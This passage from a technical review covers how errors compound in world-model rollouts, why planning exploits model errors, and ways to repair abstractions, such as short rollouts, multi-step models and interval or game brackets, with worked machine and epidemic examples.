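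Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, succeeded with much longer rollouts. They trained policies for simulated robots from recorded data alone. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest rollouts lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps. On 12 walking and running datasets, the policies scored 80.1 on average, against 83.6 for the best earlier method. When the researchers made rollouts stop much sooner, the score fell to 22.5.

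Several conditions helped. Ni and colleagues used an ensemble of 100 models and stopped a rollout when the models' predictions differed more than they ever did on the recorded data. They could also start rollouts from any point in a recorded trajectory. Each model used layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal values and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without it, the predicted states in one running task began to grow out of control after about 10 steps.

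The method did poorly on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must get through a maze. It scored 28.8, while the best earlier model-based method scored 64.9. Ni and colleagues attribute this partly to data that covered too few situations and to the robot's frequent contact with its surroundings, which is hard to model.

These scores don't show that the predicted state is accurate after hundreds of steps. The learning program estimates a plan's value by adding the rollout's rewards to a separate estimate of all later rewards. That separate estimate was often far too high, and a longer rollout gives it less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, its weight is 0.90 after 10 steps but only 0.13 after 200. So a long rollout can improve the policy just by being less wrong than the estimate it replaces. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true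 environment, which a planner with only old records could not do.

In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect with the world model DreamerV3 on a simulated two-legged walker. A policy trained on 15-step rollouts scored about 955, while one trained on 64-step rollouts scored about 400. They do not claim that the model's errors caused the drop, because long training rollouts can cause other difficulties.

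The main experiment changed the friction of the floor. As friction fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the policy's real score dropped from about 650 to about 200. The researchers gave the model five observations from each floor, ran it forward for 64 steps, and measured how far the predicted motion departed from constant velocity. This departure changed with friction in the real physics but barely changed in the model. Five observations cover less than one stride, so they may contain too little evidence that the floor is slippery.

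Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts that became too unfamiliar, whereas Schäfer and colleagues deliberately changed the environment. This difference matters to planners because a rollout can remain stable for a long time under familiar conditions and still fail to show what an intervention would do.

### Testing whether an event happens

Robotics researchers have begun to test world models on how well they predict whether a robot completes its task. *PrimeSim* (2026) took eight policies with success rates from 29.3 to 85.0 per cent and ran each from the same 300 starting states, once in a standard simulator and once in a learned model. The learned model's success rates differed from the simulator's by 2.8 percentage points on average, which is about as much as a success rate measured from 300 starts varies by chance.

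A second model in the same test had an average error of 8.3 points, but it underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Someone using it to choose a policy would get the least accurate predictions for the best ones.

A model can also have a low average error while missing most of the events. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed the recorded actions of seven policies from 105 real episodes. The predicted success rates were off by only 4.76 percentage points on average, but the model reproduced just a third of the real successes. The published percentages imply that only 9 of the 105 episodes succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have had an average error of only about 8.6 points.

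A high correlation between predicted and real success rates can also occur when the predictions are consistently too high or too low. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six policies in the same 90 sessions and found a correlation of 0.983. Adding 10 points to every prediction would not change that correlation.

*DreamTrue* (2026) found an upward bias of this kind. Existing models often showed a robot completing a task after a grasp that had failed in the reference simulator, which made weak policies look better than they were. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 points. Its average signed error was 0.42 points, so its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

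*ViTacWorld* (2026) compared 600 real robot trials with 600 predicted ones and found that the predicted success rates were off by 12.33 points on average. It notes that overall rates can match even when the outcomes of individual trials do not. A test for a planner who cares about particular events should therefore count false alarms and missed events separately.

It may be unclear whether a rollout failed because of the policy or the model. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a rollout in which a robot picks up the right object, but the object then disappears because of an error in the model. A yes-or-no score would count this as a failure of the robot's policy. *RoboWorld* instead gives partial credit for progress before the error, which helps in judging the policy. Someone testing the model should still count the disappearance as a model error.

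### Why planning makes the error worse

A planning program that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans each have a true value of 50, and the model's estimates have independent random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will typically be about 62.5, so the chosen plan looks 12.5 better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the gap grows to about 19. Testing the model on randomly chosen plans would show no bias, because the errors average zero across all plans.

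Searching for actions with the model can also lead to larger errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a program searching for actions selects them only for their predicted results, so it often proposes sequences unlike those in the training data. The model is less accurate on those sequences, and its errors accumulate as the rollout continues.

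Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on 148 problems in which a simulated agent had to get through a door in a wall. Their planning program used a published world model called DINO-WM. In each round, the program tried 300 action sequences in the model, kept the 30 whose predicted results were closest to the goal, and based the next round's sequences on those. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the simulator.

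The success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted that the plans were getting closer and closer to the goal. Within the first 30 rounds, the program found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those.

The model's predicted distance from the goal was hardly better than chance at distinguishing the plans that failed from those that worked. Limiting each action to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost solutions from 52 to 37 per cent, but much of the problem remained.

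Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planning method. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent. In the wall task, the program exploited errors caused by incorrect position labels in the training data. A model retrained with corrected labels reached a success rate of 82 per cent.

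Rollout tests should therefore include the plans that the program selects after its normal amount of searching. Tian and colleagues suggest running their test on about 50 problems first. They also stopped the search at several points, which shows whether more planning is helping or just finding more flaws in the model.

Policies that learn inside a model can exploit it too. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to avoid fireballs in a learned version of the video game Doom. One agent learned to extinguish the fireballs, which is impossible in the real game (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). Adding randomness to the model made such flaws harder to exploit. An agent trained in the more random version survived an average of 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game.

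### A test on causal abstractions of simulators

*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of a causal abstraction run through time. A surrogate is a simpler model used in place of a simulator that takes a lot of computation to run. The low-level model simulated an epidemic on a grid, in which each person was susceptible, infected or recovered and could catch the disease only from neighbours. The abstraction map τ counted the people in each of the three groups at every step.

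The intervention was a lockdown that began between steps 5 and 10 and temporarily reduced transmission to zero. Dyer and colleagues built three surrogates. One used standard epidemic equations, one used a recurrent neural network (which carries information from step to step), and one combined the two. They fixed τ in advance but learned the intervention map ω together with each surrogate.

They trained one version of each surrogate on simulations without lockdowns and another on a mixture of simulations with and without them. They then compared each version's predictions with 1,000 new simulations of each type. The table gives the median, over five repeats, of the squared error averaged over the whole trajectory.

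| Surrogate | Training runs | Error, mixed test | Error, no-lockdown test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | No lockdowns | 2.24 | 0.44 |
| Equations | Mixed | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Neural network | No lockdowns | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| Neural network | Mixed | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Combination | No lockdowns | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| Combination | Mixed | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Training on lockdowns reduced error on the mixed test by a factor of 14 for the neural network, 5.5 for the combination, and 2.7 for the equations. Without this training, the neural network had by far the largest error once the test included lockdowns. Testing it only without interventions would not have revealed this problem, because it was very accurate on ordinary epidemics.

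The improvement came with higher error on epidemics without lockdowns. Error there rose by about 40 per cent for the neural network and the combination. It more than quadrupled for the equations, presumably because they were too rigid to fit both situations well. The other two may have an advantage partly because counts leave out where the infected people are, and a recurrent network can use earlier counts to make up for some of that missing information.

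The errors also affected which policy looked best. In the simulator, every lockdown led to fewer infections over the whole period than no lockdown. The neural network trained without lockdowns did not rank "no lockdown" worst in any of its five repeats, and it ranked it best in one. None of the surrogates trained on lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" best, though the equations failed to rank it worst in two of five repeats.

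Dyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated ecosystem of grass, sheep and wolves, where the intervention introduced bears. Training on the intervention halved the neural network's error and reduced the combination's by about 20 per cent. The equations' error fell by about 80 per cent but remained more than 20 times as high as that of either of the other two. The benefit of training on interventions varied greatly with the system and the type of surrogate.

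### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares errors in end-state values with errors in trajectory values for the same model and rollouts. Lambert and colleagues measured the state at each step, and the robot studies measured whether a task succeeded. Dyer and colleagues averaged the error over all steps, so small errors earlier could hide a large one near the end. They also averaged over interventions and acknowledge that the surrogate may predict some of them badly even if the average error is low.

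Ni and colleagues came closest, plotting the error in the predicted state and the bias in the predicted reward at each step for 200 rollouts of one running task. They did not report the error in cumulative reward, where those biases would add up, or the error in any path event.

The epidemic simulator would suit the missing test well. From each saved run, a researcher could calculate the number of people infected at the last step, the total number of infections, and whether infections ever exceeded the number of hospital beds. People in this simulation can lose their immunity, so the disease may settle at a steady level. If it does, the error in the number infected at the last step might stop growing while the error in total infections kept rising. Plotting all three errors against the horizon would show whether this happens.

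## Choosing a repair when the error is too large

A rollout test measures the error, but choosing a repair requires knowing its cause. The simplest cause is a wrong parameter value. In the model of the first machine, the switching probability is 0.02, but the true value is 0.01. It could be re-estimated from records of ordinary operation. With 10,000 recorded steps, the estimate would typically be within about 0.001 of the true value, and the error in the expected number of switches over 300 steps would fall from 3 to about 0.3.

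For the machine with a fixed load, the error comes from what the abstraction leaves out, so more records would not help. Most repairs also help with only some values, so the planner has to consider the value as well as the cause of the error.

### Short rollouts from observed states

If errors build up because a model runs on its own predictions, one remedy is to run it for fewer steps and start again from a real state. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained policies for simulated robots this way. Their program, MBPO, picks a state the robot visited, runs the model for k steps from there, and uses the result as training data. Many short rollouts replace a few long ones, so k can be much smaller than the length of the task.

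They prove a limit on how far these rollouts can overstate a policy's real value. Let p be the largest total variation distance between the new policy's choice of action and that of the policy that collected the data. Let ε be the model's one-step error under the new policy, and let rewards be at most r. The limit is

2r × [γᵏ⁺¹p/(1 − γ)² + γᵏp/(1 − γ) + kε/(1 − γ)].

The first two terms shrink as k grows, because the rollout depends less on the old policy. The third grows with k, because the model adds error at each step. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the limit is lowest at about 230 steps if ε is 0.01 and at about 70 steps if ε is 0.05. If ε is above 0.1, the limit is lowest when the model isn't used. These numbers show only the direction of the trade-off, since the limit is far above the largest possible value.

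In experiments, much shorter rollouts worked best. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule increased k from 1 to 15 during training, and a fixed k of 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these produced worse policies, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On a four-legged robot, MBPO learned as much from 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did from 3 million. Short rollouts remain a common remedy, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

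Restarting is possible only if observations keep arriving while the plan is under way, so it can't help a planner who needs a forecast for step 100 today. Suppose the owner of the first machine, still using the wrong switching probability, checks its condition every ten steps and makes a new ten-step forecast each time. Over 100 steps, the expected error in total working time falls from 9.5 steps to 2.2. But the forecasts still add up to two switches when the true expected number is one. Restarting removes the error carried forward in the predicted state, but not a bias that the model adds at every step.

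### Letting uncertainty set the length

Later methods stop each rollout when the model's predictions become too uncertain, usually judged by how much the predictions of an ensemble differ. Ni and colleagues found that this uncertainty varies greatly even among recorded states, so they choose where a rollout should stop instead of setting a maximum number of steps.

Frauenknecht and colleagues use two limits, one on the estimated loss of information at a single step and one on the total along the rollout. The second catches rollouts in which every step looks acceptable but the errors have accumulated. On the hopping robot, their rollouts lasted up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO and 10 for the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), which also adapts rollout length to the model's certainty. Their rollouts were longer than those of earlier methods on every task in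 the main comparison except the four-legged robot. Learning became unstable on a simulated humanoid, and they mainly suspect the part of the program that learns from the rollouts, not the rollouts themselves.

The same idea can also improve the model itself. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained models of a four-legged robot on their own rollouts and stopped each rollout when five prediction heads disagreed too much. The rollouts were short early in training and lengthened as the models improved.

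| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after a warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Length set by uncertainty | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The model trained on 8-step rollouts was the best of the three over 32 steps and the worst over 160. A planner who compared them only over 32 steps would have chosen the worst model for a 160-step forecast.

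Stopping rollouts early can distort the estimated probability of an event. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts stop early without an accident, and 2 of the other 90 contain one. Ignoring the stopped rollouts gives an estimate of about 2 per cent. But those 10 may have stopped because they were heading into unusual and dangerous states, where the model's predictions were uncertain. Counting their outcomes as unknown gives a range of 2 to 12 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. A stopping rule based on disagreement between models also cannot detect an error that all the models share.

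### Predicting many steps at once

A model can also avoid using its own predicted states as inputs by predicting distant states directly. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) train a separate function for each number of steps ahead. The five-step function takes the starting state and five actions, and predicts the state after the fifth. Every prediction in a rollout therefore starts from the same real state. If a policy has to choose the actions, it uses the intermediate predicted states to do so, but the model never uses those states as inputs for the next prediction.

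Their bound on a one-step model's error in total reward over H steps counts an early mistake many times, because it affects every later reward. With H = 8 and an average error of e per step, the bound is proportional to 28e. For the multi-step model it is proportional to 7e, provided that the predictions for longer distances are also off by only e. The multi-step model's advantage therefore depends on distant states not being much harder to predict directly than near ones.

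Asadi and colleagues tested look-aheads of up to eight steps on three standard control tasks, averaging over 100 runs. When they used the models to estimate the value of actions during training, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model on all three tasks. Training H functions takes H times the computation of training one, but the total running time was always less than double.

Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Imperfect Models*, found that for linear systems, the choice between direct multi-step prediction and a one-step model depends on whether the model sees the full state. If it does, the one-step model has lower error once there is plenty of data. If part of the state is hidden, the multi-step model can be much better. The longer *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) adds proofs for a compromise,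 a one-step model trained to minimise its error over several steps, which performs between the other two in both cases.

A one-step model has an advantage with full information because it has fewer numbers to estimate. Suppose a quantity keeps half its value at each step and receives random noise. According to the formulas in the 2026 paper, limited data causes about 23 times as much squared error in a direct five-step prediction as in a five-step rollout. If the quantity keeps 90 per cent of its value at each step, the ratio is only about 1.3.

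When a variable is hidden, more data cannot remove the one-step model's error. In one example, an observer sees a noisy reading of one variable while a second, unseen variable pushes it up or down. Disturbances in the real system eventually fade by about 10 per cent per step. In the fitted one-step model they fade by only 1 per cent, because it treats the effect of the hidden variable as persistence in the visible one. When the predictions were used to control systems of this kind, in one case only the direct multi-step model kept the system stable. A small nonlinear test gave the same ordering as the theory, with and without full information.

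The machine with a fixed load belongs to the second case. A direct model, trained on the conditions of many machines at the start and 100 steps later, would give a 0.75 chance that a machine working at the start is working at step 100. The one-step model gives 0.57. The direct model does not need the load as an input, as long as future machines have the same mix of loads as the training machines.

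### What a multi-step model leaves out

A model that predicts only step 100 cannot be used to answer questions about earlier steps. Separate predictions for every step are enough to calculate a machine's expected working time, which is the sum of its probabilities of working at each step. They are not enough to calculate the probability that it never stopped, because they don't specify how working at one step depends on working at another. For example, if the machine has a 0.9 chance of working at each of two steps, the chance that it works at both could be anything from 0.8 to 0.9.

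The planner can avoid this by training a model to predict the memory variable itself, such as the flag for "ever stopped" at step 100. But each new question then needs its own model and training data.

A model that jumps ten steps at a time also cannot represent an intervention at step 4, such as a repair, unless that intervention is one of its inputs. Two possible actions at each step give 1,024 possible ten-step plans, and the records will probably cover few of them. Direct prediction therefore works best for an end-state value or a running total under a small number of plans.

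### Training a model on its own mistakes

One-step models that predict single steps well but go wrong in rollouts, like the one that failed on the video game Shooter, may still work if they are trained differently. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* reuses the training data as a set of corrections. The model makes a prediction, receives that prediction as its next input, and learns to output the real next state. Talvitie calls his version of this method hallucinated replay. He proves that how well a model supports planning is more closely related to its ability to correct itself than to its one-step error.

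This repair works best when differences between the prediction and the record come from the model's mistakes rather than from chance. In Talvitie's example, someone flips a coin only once, and any mismatch between the predicted and recorded results would teach the model that coins turn over by themselves.

### Brackets instead of a single number

When a macro-state is known to combine states that behave differently, but separating them is impractical, the model can give a lower and an upper bound on the value. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with a new way of grouping states.

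Their running example is an electric taxi that must pick up a passenger on a grid without running out of battery. A state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, its battery level from 0 to 5, and whether the passenger is on board. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the taxi stuck in traffic, and the battery drains either way. One corner of the grid has a charging station. A 3 × 3 grid has 93 states, and a 100 × 100 grid has about 10 million.

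The method computes the lowest achievable probability of running out of battery for every state and marks the states with good values. It then describes each state by simple facts, such as "battery at least 1" or "x at least 2". A set of facts is a cause if every possible state that satisfies it is good and no smaller part of the set guarantees this. These causes are sufficient conditions within a known model, so they differ from the effects of interventions.

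States that satisfy exactly the same causes go into one group. In the example, one group contains every state in which the taxi is at the charging corner with at least one unit of battery, regardless of the exact charge or the passenger's state.

The abstract model also needs transition probabilities for each group. Suppose that under some action, one state in a group moves to a certain place with probability 0.1 and the other never does. Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways to combine them:

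- Averaging gives a probability of 0.05.
- An interval model keeps the whole range from 0 to 0.1, then computes the value for the best and the worst probabilities in that range.
- A game model adds an opponent who chooses which of the original states the system is really in, after which the planner chooses an action. Letting the opponent help the planner gives the other limit.

The interval and game models provably enclose the true value of every state in the group, while averaging gives no such guarantee. In one counterexample, the best plan reaches the goal with probability 0.6. Averaging over two of the states lowers the computed probability to 0.5. Adding a third state to the group raises it to 1, because the averaged state offers another chance of success at every step, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

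For the machine with a fixed load, the switching probability lies between 0 and 0.02. If the machine starts out working, the bracket for its probability of working is 0.82 to 1 after 10 steps and 0.13 to 1 after 100. An owner who will accept any machine with at least a 75 per cent chance of working after 10 steps can decide from the 10-step bracket, but the 100-step bracket is too wide for most decisions.

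The brackets for "never stopped" are the same, and these cannot be narrowed without information about the load, because the true probability after 100 steps is 0.13 with a heavy load and 1 with a light load. For the end state, the true probabilities are 0.51 and 1. The lower limit for the end state is too pessimistic because the worst case combines a heavy load whenever the machine is working with a light load whenever it is stopped, which is impossible if the load is fixed.

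### How well the brackets worked

Schmidt and colleagues tested their method on standard models of grid worlds, network protocols and scheduling. The simplest grouping kept fewer than 20 per cent of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. A finer version, which repeats the search for causes on successive slices of the state space, gave narrow brackets on 10 of 14 but good policies on only 5. The more common approach, dropping whole variables that play no part in any cause, left the model unchanged in 38 per cent of the benchmarks.

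The choice among the three kinds of abstract model also mattered. The interval model's bracket ran from 0 to 1 on about half the benchmarks, which is useless to a planner. The game model usually gave narrower brackets because its opponent can only choose states that exist and cannot combine the extremes of several states. Averaging produced nearly perfect policies in almost half the experiments and reasonable ones in about 35 of 44, but in the rest it could be badly wrong without any warning.

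The method's main limit is that it has to solve the full model before simplifying it, and some searches for causes had not finished after 12 hours. One way to avoid this is to find the causes in a small version of a problem and apply them to a larger one. That reduced the large models to less than 20 per cent of their size, but while some of the resulting policies were close to optimal, others were as bad as the worst possible policy. The experiments tested only the probability of reaching or avoiding certain states, not counts or running totals.

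### Restoring what the value needs

A wide bracket shows where the abstraction is too coarse. For the machine, the bracket is wide only because the abstraction leaves out the load, so the obvious refinement is to keep the load in the state. The model then has four states instead of two, with a separate switching probability for each load. This grouping is lumpable, so its predictions stay exact at every horizon.

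The table compares the two models after 100 steps for a machine that starts out working with a random load. Wear is again the number of steps the machine works under heavy load.

| Quantity | Truth | Without the load (2 states) | With the load (4 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of working at the end | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Probability of never having stopped | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Expected wear | 30.9 | 35.6, counting half of each working step | 30.9 |

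Both models need a flag to compute the second row. In the third row, the two-state model's estimate is too high because heavily loaded machines spend more time stopped.

The four-state model helps even if the owner has no sensor for the load. It can start with equal probabilities for the two loads and still give the correct averages. If the machine stops, the owner knows that its load is heavy and can update the forecast.

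A memory variable can sometimes stand in for the missing detail. The more steps a machine goes from the start without a switch, the more likely it is that its load is light, and a model that counts these steps would also be exact for machines that start out working. But over 100 steps it would need about 100 states, while a model that includes the load needs only four. When both repairs are possible, restoring the missing detail usually takes fewer states than tracking its effects.

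Refinement produces a very large model when many details matter. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so 20 variables multiply the number by about a million. Adding a counter for up to 100 switches brings even the small machine model to 404 states, although half of these cannot occur if the owner knows the starting condition.

Adding variables also leaves less data for estimating each probability. If only 1 per cent of 10,000 recorded steps were under heavy load, the owner would have 100 steps for estimating that switching probability and would expect to see only two switches. The refined model's one-step error for heavy loads could then be larger than the planner can accept. It therefore makes sense to add only the variables that affect the stated value, starting with those whose influence lasts longest.

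### When no repair is enough

Some errors grow too fast for better data to help much. For the population that grows by 10 per cent per step, halving the one-step error extends the useful forecast by only about seven steps. Keeping the error below one animal after 100 steps would require a one-step error of about 0.000007 animals. A planner can instead shorten the horizon or predict a different value, such as a long-run average, if the system has a stable one.

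In other cases the necessary information is unavailable. If nobody can measure the load or infer it from the record, no model can predict the wear on a particular machine, though a model may still predict the average for a fleet. A question without a deadline may depend on a transition so rare that it has never appeared in the data. And if an intervention is unlike anything in the records and there is no trustworthy simulator, a rollout test cannot show whether the model correctly predicts the intervention's effects.

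The planner should stop using the model for that value if the model still predicts it no better than a simple baseline, or if the value's bracket includes outcomes that would lead to different decisions. The same model may still be good enough for another value.

| What the tests show | Likely fault | Repair | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rates are wrong from the first step, whatever the history | Wrong numbers in the equations | Refit on records that cover the planned conditions and interventions | New data |
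| Trajectories with different values look identical to the model | The abstraction cannot express the value | Restore the missing variable, or add a memory variable if the model already has the information | More states, and less data for each |
| Older history improves the next prediction | A discarded detail carries memory | Restore the detail, or predict the horizon directly | Direct prediction omits how events at different steps go together |
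| Single steps are accurate, but rollouts reach impossible states | The model cannot handle its own errors | Train it on its own predictions, or predict many steps at once | Self-correction can teach false patterns in random systems |
| Errors build up, but new observations keep arriving | The predicted state drifts from the real one | Use short rollouts and restart from observed states | A bias in counts remains |
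| Ensemble members disagree in some states | Too little data there | Stop the rollout and count its outcome as unknown | Shared errors go unnoticed |
| States in one group behave differently, and separating them costs too much | The grouping is too coarse | Report a bracket from an interval or game model | The bracket may be too wide to use |
| Chosen plans do much worse than predicted | The search exploits the model's errors | Search less, and add real outcomes of the chosen plans to the data | Real trials of plans that may fail |
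| After repair, the model does not beat the baseline, or the bracket does not settle the decision | The value is out of reach at this horizon | Do not use the model for this value | Shorten the horizon, change the value or decide without the model |
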